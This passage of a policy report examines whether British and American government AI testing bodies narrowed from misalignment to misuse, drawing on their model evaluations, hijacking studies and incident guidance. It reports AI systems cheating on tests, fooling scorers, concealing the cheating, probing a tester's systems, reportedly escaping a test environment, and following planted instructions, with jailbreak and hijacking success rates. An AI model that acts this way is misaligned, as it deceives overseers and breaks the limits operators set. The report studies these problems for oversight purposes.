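In Britain, most of the immediate criticism concerned bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations. According to the article, the old remit also included the risk of AI becoming autonomous, but it quotes neither expert on that risk.

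Meyer (2025), in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Meyer asked Hogarth, the institute's chair, why, but the article records no answer. The inference was fair at the time, because the press release listed only things people do with AI. Kyle's letter and statement undercut it ten days later. It is not known whether the criticism prompted Kyle to add the warning.

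AI Now raised a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate security weaknesses in frontier AI, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would lead to systems being approved for defence use before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships, and the government had announced one with Anthropic in the same press release, though through a separate unit. On this view, the quality and independence of the tests matter more than whether they cover misuse, misalignment or both.

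Carvao (2025) was critical of the American change, while Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whom MacKenzie quoted, viewed it favourably. Their views are compatible, because Carvao was writing about the purpose of the testing and Carson about its continuation. Carson pointed to the center's focus on model evaluation and on security vulnerabilities in both domestic and foreign models, and said the challenge for lawmakers was to give it enough resources and authority. Neither addressed misalignment directly.

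A January 2026 hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) describes Lutnick as having restructured the institute "and its responsibilities". This is a stronger claim than Carson's, and it comes from the Republican majority, which had little reason to exaggerate a break with safety work.

### Did bias go, while misalignment merely went unmentioned?

Both governments may have set out mainly to drop bias and related social harms, and left misalignment out of their announcements without deciding anything about it. This explanation falls between the narrowing and continuity readings, and the mandates allow a partial test of it.

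| Subject | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, before March 2025 | US, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Bias or fairness | Listed | Ruled out | In the consortium agreement | Not listed |
| Autonomy or loss of control | Listed | In the letter and statement only | Listed | Not listed |

This explanation fits Britain well. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on bias. That was wrong about the founding paper but about right for the published tests. The May 2024 results and the two joint reports with the Americans included no tests for bias or misalignment, so before the renaming both subjects were in the founding paper but missing from the main published results. The government then put in writing that the team would not work on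 bias, but told Parliament that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves. If security framing had simply pushed out everything except misuse, the government would have dropped both subjects.

The American texts fit this pattern less well. The Action Plan follows it, directing NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that use AI, but not references to loss of control. However, NIST had already removed "AI safety" from the consortium agreement, and Lutnick's list did not include autonomy, which the 2024 memorandum had named. No minister or secretary compensated for these omissions with a warning like Kyle's. The closest American equivalent is the passage on interpretability and control, which was motivated by concern about unreliable systems in defence.

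## What has the US center tested since June 2025?

The US center published six evaluations of AI models between its renaming in June 2025 and early December 2026, all of Chinese models. Five are in NIST's news list for the center, and the sixth has its own NIST page. The center also has agreements to test American models before release, but the list contains no full report on an American model from this period. The public record therefore shows fairly well how the center examines Chinese models, but very little about the rest of its work.

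### Six evaluations of Chinese models

| Published | Model | Subjects | Propensity test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, hijacking, safeguards, censorship, adoption | Censorship only |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Censorship only |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | None |
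| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability, cyber, hijacking, safeguards | None |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Cyber | None |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | None known |

The first evaluation mostly compared two countries' models. The center ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests, and also compared their prices and popularity. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick called the result "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely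 as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

The censorship tests come closest to measuring propensity, because they check whether a model follows the Chinese Communist Party line without being told to. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions in four languages and measured what share of the party's talking points its answers agreed with. It put the share at about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The developer probably intended this behaviour, or at least accepted it. A foreign company using the model might not want it, and in that limited sense the model would be acting against its operator's wishes. Even so, a censored answer is weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its operators or resist being stopped.

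By May 2026 the main question was how far China lagged behind. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the two determine the chance of success:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

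The center estimates each model's ability by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. It then converts ability into points, with each additional 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by roughly 13. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

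This is a sensible way to combine uneven test results into one number, but the number describes only ability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the broadest of the 2026 evaluations. It covers hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, all of which concern what a person could get the model to do. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The center concluded that the safeguards did not fully prevent help with an attack when the request lacked openly malicious wording. It added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards anyway.

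### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights available by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due. That speed limited the work, and the assessment covers a selected set of hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

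One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The early stages are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later the model has to read and change the program's memory, and the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

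Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 could still score 32 per cent because the test gives credit for partial progress. The center explained in its GLM-5.2 report that it checks for 16 signs of progress on each flaw, or 656 in total. If the joint assessment used the same scoring, Kimi K3 showed about 210 of them.

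The model might sometimes succeed at tasks like these, even though it scored zero out of 41. If its true success rate were 7 per cent, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20. Small differences in the overall score also need some caution, since GLM-5.2 got 21 per cent in its own report and 24 per cent in this one.

The testers also told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven of ten. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

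The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route through it. The two institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

### What a hacking score leaves out

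In the joint assessment, the model completed the full attack on this network in roughly 10% of attempts. The testers told it to attack in every run, so the assessment doesn't show how often it would try to break in uninvited. At that success rate, a model that tried on 2% of its assignments would complete about 2 attacks per thousand assignments, while one that tried on every assignment would complete about 100.

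The low success rate is only weak reassurance about misalignment, since a model that gets halfway through a company's network may already have done damage. The assessment also includes one finding about behaviour, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. This is evidence about misuse, because it shows only that the model attacked when told to.

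Evidence about what Kimi K3 does without being asked came from outside government. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported the incident said the model was "very good at following a goal by any means necessary" (quoted in Khanna, 2026). A test of whether Kimi K3 stays within its permissions might have revealed this tendency.

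The contrast is sharper for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the center published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September, rating it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

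In October the private security firm Irregular reported on the same model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). It also cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). So within six weeks of the center's assessment, a private evaluator had tested both the model's capabilities and whether it followed instructions, and had released both sets of results. The center may have run similar tests without publishing them. If it didn't run them, technical difficulty probably wasn't the reason.

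### Counting the outputs

NIST's list contains 16 items from after the June 2025 renaming. It omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, which brings the total to 17, so it may omit others too.

| Class | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 0 |
| Oversight | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 17 |
| *Foreign-model evaluations* | 0 | 6 |

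The four misuse entries are the reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things beyond their own knowledge. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The oversight entries are guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a study of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. The other three model evaluations are in the last class because they mainly compared Chinese models with American ones. The rest of that class consists of agreements with other organisations, notes on statistics and measurement, and work on standards.

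Some of these entries could be classified differently. The oversight entries cover procedures and do not test a model, so a stricter reader would move them to "other". Work on the security of AI agents and a 2025 post on the center's collaboration with American developers could move to misuse. The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 includes substantial material on misuse.

Misuse fell from five of seven entries before the renaming to four of 17 after it, and would reach only seven if all six model evaluations counted as misuse. The narrowing reading would lead people to expect misuse to grow at the expense of misalignment, but misuse's share shrank and misalignment had no entries to begin with. The clearest change is that evaluations of foreign models rose from none to six. Much of the center's published work after the renaming measured a rival country's progress, a purpose that the usual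 argument over misuse and misalignment overlooks.

### American models and the testing agreements

The published reports include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41 per cent for GPT-5.5. For tests of ability, the center used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so the companies probably gave the center access. The center published the scores without describing how the American models behave when nobody asks them to hack.

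The center has done far more testing than its public reports show. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and research the security of advanced AI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), a summary of NIST's notice. At most six of them had been published, though NIST may count evaluations differently: the joint tests of Sonnet and o1, the trial exercise on Llama 3.1, and the first three evaluations of Chinese models. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

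Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's own agreement in more detail. Microsoft said it would work with NIST on better ways to probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes". The two would develop shared datasets and procedures for assessing safety, security and robustness. The work would also build on Microsoft's research into detecting compromised models.

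"Unexpected behaviors" is the best candidate for evidence that testing for misalignment continued in public accounts of the center's work with American companies. Microsoft mentioned it separately from misuse, so the company and the center evidently had more than misuse in mind. The phrase could refer to a model disobeying its operator, but it could also refer to crashes or nonsensical answers. It also describes plans to develop methods, and nobody has published results from them.

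The center also signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, in February 2025, before the renaming. The partnership's first public product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry.

DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and it is partly meant to measure how much a beginner gains from using a model. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Even when the models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. DualChem is about misuse, but it is not in the count because Scale published it. Its publication shows that some results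 of the center's work on advanced models can still reach the public through partners.

### What stopped in June 2026?

It became uncertain whether the center would keep publishing after President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. According to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026) to two senior officials, it also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

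A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center would probably keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

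If the pause ever applied to every model, it was short. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment, which it had completed on 8 July. It published an evaluation of Kimi K3 within a week and one of GLM-5.3 in September. That made three evaluations in two months, as many as it had published in the seven months from the end of September 2025 to the start of May 2026.

The Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. NIST's list also includes the guidance on incidents and the draft on uplift, both issued under the center's autumn 2026 name. The center may have stopped publishing model evaluations, since the list shows none after 17 September. But that was only seven weeks before the report, and 20 weeks had passed between the evaluations of December 2025 and May 2026.

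The center did stop publishing one kind of result, its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked why, since Trump's Action Plan had called for them. The last such result was in the Kimi K2 Thinking report of December 2025. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May 2026 already lacked a censorship test, so the omission began at least a month before the June order and must have had another cause at first.

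The last full public report on an American model was the o1 report of December 2024, 18 months before the pause. The June instruction may have blocked reports that were about to appear, but it did not end a regular series.

Officials probably paused all model reports in June and soon made an exception for Chinese models, mainly for tests of their hacking abilities. No public document sets out such a rule. In his letter of 26 June, Budd asked officials to let the center publish where possible, arguing that its research helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. It is not known whether the letter made any difference.

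The pause is weak evidence that the center gave up on misalignment, because it applied to model reviews in general. According to Gizmodo's summary, it came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause does show that security framing can also hide work on misalignment from the public, along with all other testing, when officials treat test results as sensitive national security information.

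### A framework that stayed secret

Trump's order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The White House still had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

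The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the government's AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded with 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It then declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

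Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework includes any test for misalignment, though the order behind it suggests a focus on hacking. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order's aim as overseeing the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. According to Budd, the agencies that measure hacking ability also decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If they set that threshold by hacking ability alone, a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators would fall below it. Such a model may be unlikely, since skills tend to improve together, but a threshold based on one danger can still determine which models get tested for others.

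### Reporting to the White House

By November the center's position in government had also become unclear. It still belonged to the Commerce Department, but the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The story, by the Associated Press, relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

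Some critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Either outcome could affect work on misalignment. A finding that a leading American model disobeyed its operators would be awkward for an administration that promotes American AI, but the president's staff would find it hard to ignore if it reached them directly.

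In September, after several alarming reports that AI systems might escape their makers' control, Trump publicly asked leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check that they were doing so.

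## Do tests for cheating, hijacked agents and hidden backdoors count as work on misalignment?

The count lists none of the US center's publications under misalignment, either before or after the renaming. That result depends partly on how borderline work is classified. The center has tested whether outsiders can hijack AI agents, it has a duty to look for hidden behaviour in Chinese models, and it has caught American models cheating on its own tests. In each case, an AI system does something its operator did not want. If all three count as misalignment, the center never stopped working on it.

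One way to sort these tests is to ask whether the unwanted behaviour would remain if no hostile person were involved, either now or during the model's training. If it would, it comes from the model; otherwise, a person was causing it.

The center made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST listed risks from agents that read hostile data, from models that somebody has tampered with, and from models that do harm with no attacker present. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) illustrates the last group with models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". (Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose.) The center also asked how to test, monitor and constrain agents, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. So seven months after the renaming, the center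 was openly treating misalignment as a computer security risk, a threat to the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of systems. That description would not easily cover a model that flattered its user into a bad decision.

### When a stranger gives the orders

Agent hijacking works because an agent receives its instructions and the messages it reads in much the same way, as text, so a stranger can insert commands into the messages. The center published its first study of the problem on 17 January 2025, when its name still included "safety". NIST has since revised the page, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, to credit the renamed center, but the catalogue entry for the code, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, still uses the old name.

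The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich had built, and ran agents based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. While doing an ordinary task, each agent came across a planted message with instructions to do something else, and the attack succeeded if the agent followed them. The center added assignments that would do more harm, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then designed attacks for this model, and the best one worked 81 per cent of the time.

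Repeating each of five malicious tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 25 would fail is 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have been close to 100 per cent. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks almost every time. The score depends heavily on which attacks the testers use, and it is little evidence of what the agent does when nobody attacks it.

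After the renaming, the center used the same kind of test to compare models from different countries. In its DeepSeek evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek's agents were about 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials in simulation. By July 2026 the center had its own private test, HijackEval. CAISI reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

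The center also helped analyse a public competition, together with the UK institute, several AI companies and Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted it. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Tests for agent hijacking belong under misuse, because they mainly measure how easily outsiders can fool an agent, and there is nothing to observe without an attacker. There is still a serious case for calling hijacking misalignment, since the agent carries out the attacker's intentions instead of its user's, and a well-aligned agent ought to know whose instructions count. The tests are evidence that the center continued security work it had started under its old name, but they don't support either side on misalignment.

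### Hidden behaviour that somebody planted

Backdoors are harder to classify because the person who planted the behaviour may no longer be involved when the model acts on it. Who planted it also determines whose intentions the model violates. If the developer did, the model behaves as the developer intended but against the intentions of the company using it. An outsider who poisons the training data can make the model violate the intentions of both the developer and the company.

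*AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, ranks such attacks by sophistication. The least sophisticated give a model a consistent political slant, which ordinary testing can find fairly easily. Attacks that make a model respond to a trigger phrase, for instance by writing insecure code, rank higher, and those that give it "sophisticated secret loyalties" rank higher still. The center's censorship tests, which it stopped publishing after December 2025, looked for the least sophisticated kind.

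It has published no results on the others. NIST still assigns it to assess the possibility of backdoors in adversaries' systems, but none of its six published evaluations of Chinese models examined backdoors. Nobody argues that the Trump administration lost interest in Chinese backdoors. The testers may have found nothing, kept their findings secret or lacked a reliable method, and any of these could also explain the missing tests on misalignment. Anyone who takes those missing tests as proof of neglect has to explain why the same inference fails for backdoors.

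UK AISI has published research on how backdoors get into models. It says its October 2025 study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. This finding concerns what attackers could do, so it falls under misuse.

Searching for backdoors is closer to searching for misalignment than testing for hijacking is, because in both cases the model may behave well in an ordinary test and badly later. Researchers look for backdoors by examining a model's numerical weights for unusual patterns, or by working backwards to an input that sets off the bad behaviour. These methods can find triggers that arose by accident in training as well as ones that someone planted. However, they work best when there is a definite trigger to find. A misaligned model might respond to something vaguer, such as signs that nobody is watching, or misbehave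 without any trigger.

American officials and their partners have tended to treat backdoors as the work of attackers. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, classified backdoors and data poisoning as intentional AI incidents and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional ones. On that view, looking for backdoors builds skills that would help with misalignment, but it is work on a different problem.

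### Cheating, with no attacker involved

In late 2025 the center published a study of models that cheated on tests without any outsider causing them to. Its staff built a tool, based on a language model, to search old test records for cheating, and people checked each successful case it found. In some cases the model got an answer it was not supposed to have, and in others it satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task properly.

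| Test | Kind of cheating | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | Finding the answer | 0.3% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | Finding the answer | 0.1% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | Fooling the scorer | 0.2% |
| Attacks on known flaws (CVE-Bench) | Fooling the scorer | 4.8% |

The averages combine models that cheated at different rates. In the software test, the center ran each of five models on 498 tasks, for 2,490 runs in all. The tool found five runs (0.2 per cent) that fooled the scorer, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which did so on about 1 per cent of its tasks. CAISI reported that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On the hacking challenges, each of 14 models tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the problem, and the guesses never worked.

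Most of these models were American, so the study is a partial exception to the center's silence about how American models behave when not told to misbehave. But the study defined cheating by its effect on the measurement, because a model that finds a shortcut gets a score that overstates its ability. NIST called models' willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions "a separate and important issue", but did not discuss it further.

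The same write-up cites a more direct test, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests, so that the models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The center has not published a test of this kind itself.

The UK's AISI came closer to testing for misalignment in July 2026 with *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which opens with the question, "Can you trust an AI model to do what you intended?" AISI defined cheating as any action outside the scope of the task or against the rules. An automated monitor read the full record of each run in a set of hacking tests, including the model's written reasoning where testers had access to it. The models were told to hack, but only within stated limits, and nobody prompted them to cheat.

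All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. CyberScoop identified them as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure can't be compared with the American ones, because the UK institute counted attempts, which is close to measuring propensity, while the US center counted successes, which depend on both trying and succeeding.

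In one case the testers accidentally gave the model an impossible task. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak, but thought the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

The models also did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

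More capable models did not cheat more often in the British tests, whereas the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers had found that they generally did. Five models are too few to show whether more capable models cheat more. The UK institute thought the rate of cheating depended largely on how a developer trains its models.

The British study belongs under misalignment, because misalignment includes actions that the operator did not intend, whatever the reason, and here the operator had written down the rules. The cheating may still have been a misunderstanding. A model told to break into computers might reasonably misinterpret which computers were meant, and AISI avoided assuming any intent to deceive. The American study used similar evidence to answer a question about measurement, so it belongs under "other", though it is the most doubtful entry there. Both studies give some support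 to the continuity reading, but the British one gives much more.

### What the agencies mean by "uninstructed"

The clearest American statement about misaligned behaviour is advice to AI companies. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced agents. The headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes their subject accurately.

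NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) centres on the "control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that break the operator's rules or security measures, including unwritten ones, for limiting the task or keeping people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so a footnote excludes actions that result from planted text or a deliberate backdoor. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The document's examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders and moving physical machinery without permission. The UK institute's testing incident of July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, would probably qualify.

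The guidance is mainly about models that act outside their instructions. It uses the language of computer security, but its concern is loss of control. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They recommend limiting communication between agents so that the agents can't coordinate without permission, and paying particular attention to ways a model's weights could be copied. Other recommended practices cover shutting agents down, checking that the monitoring works and notifying the government.

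The wording also avoids any claim about a model's aims. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had used the phrase "misalignment incidents". A company can usually tell from its records that an agent broke a rule, but it may never find out whether the agent had an aim of its own. The drawback of the agencies' approach is that a list of control incidents would mix deliberate resistance with mistakes.

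The center's staff had been less precise in the spring. NIST invited people to a May workshop to discuss AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk". Raunak and Cihon's slides for the event, *AI Incident Management* (2026), put attacks on AI in one category and "misuse or malfunction" in another. They listed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut, under malfunction with hallucinations and sycophancy. The second category therefore covered both an agent that cheated and a criminal who used a chatbot to make a weapon. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of the workshop report, reports that more than 400 people took part and mentions "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction. By October the agencies had given uninstructed behaviour its own category. The center would be unlikely to define misalignment more carefully if it were losing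 interest in it.

The guidance is the best American evidence for the view that government work on misalignment continued under the security framing, but it is voluntary advice rather than a test, so this report keeps it in the oversight category.

The agencies' guidance expressly separates hijacking and backdoors from agents' uninstructed behaviour, so a defender of the center who cites the guidance as work on misalignment can't easily count the hijacking tests as well.

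### Measuring uplift

The center's draft on uplift is easier to classify. It announced the draft, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In a simple uplift study, researchers would give a model to one group of beginners and only ordinary resources to another. If 35 out of 100 people completed a laboratory task with the model and 20 out of 100 did so without it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

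In such a study, the model does what its user asks, and any danger comes from the user's goals. The result doesn't show what the model would do unasked, so the draft still counts as work on misuse. Misalignment could still distort the result. If a model deliberately gave poor help, the measured uplift would be too low, just as cheating can make a capability score too high.

The draft modestly supports the view that government evaluation narrowed from misalignment to misuse. The center is preparing formal guidance on how to measure one of the main elements of misuse, and NIST's news list shows no equivalent guidance for measuring what models do without instructions.

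### Would a security test notice?

There is good reason to expect security defences to cover misalignment. Computer security has long dealt with insiders, employees who abuse their legitimate access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in June 2026 that organisations using AI in high-stakes settings should treat the models as insider risks. A monitor can block a mass upload of customer files whether a hacker, a planted email or the model's own initiative caused it. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to the center's January request widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

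A tester has to create the conditions in which bad behaviour would appear. In a hijacking test, the tester plants a message and checks whether the agent carried out the task in it. One hypothetical email assistant might obey 30 per cent of planted messages but otherwise do as it is told. Another might ignore every planted message but, in 2 per cent of its assignments, delete emails that would reveal its own mistakes. The second assistant would get a perfect score on a hijacking test. Its deletions would be in the records, but they wouldn't affect its score.

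Someone who plans tests by listing attackers will tend to miss cases that involve no attacker. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, arranged partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. That is sensible for a guide to attacks, but a tester who used it as a checklist would never consider the second assistant, because no attacker is involved.

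The cheating studies show that security testers can find misalignment by going back through their records to look for it. Both institutes found uninvited behaviour in tests designed to measure ability. The UK institute had similar material in 2024, but its staff listed an agent's attempts to reach blocked sites as a technical limitation. In 2026 the tests were still about hacking, but the institute studied such behaviour as rule-breaking. This approach finds only misbehaviour that shows up during a test.

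### How much depends on the sorting?

The amount of published American work on misalignment changes a good deal with the rule for counting it.

| What counts as misalignment | US center before June 2025 | US center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any action against the operator's wishes | Hijacking study | Hijacking tests, cheating study, incident guidance |
| Only behaviour that no person instructed | Nothing | Cheating study, incident guidance |
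| Only tests mainly about misalignment | Nothing | Nothing |

The center's published work on misalignment doesn't decrease under any of these rules. It would appear to decrease only if one counted hijacking as misalignment before the renaming and as misuse afterwards. The center's unpublished work may still have moved away from misalignment.

Since at least November 2025, the center has had records of American models breaking the spirit of their instructions. It called this an important issue but has not published a test designed to measure how often these models do it.

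## What has the UK institute tested since February 2025?

The UK institute has published several tests of whether American models will act against the people running them, while the US center has published none. The institute announced in May 2025 that it would build such tests and published the first in November, nine months after it was renamed.

### Two plans in three months

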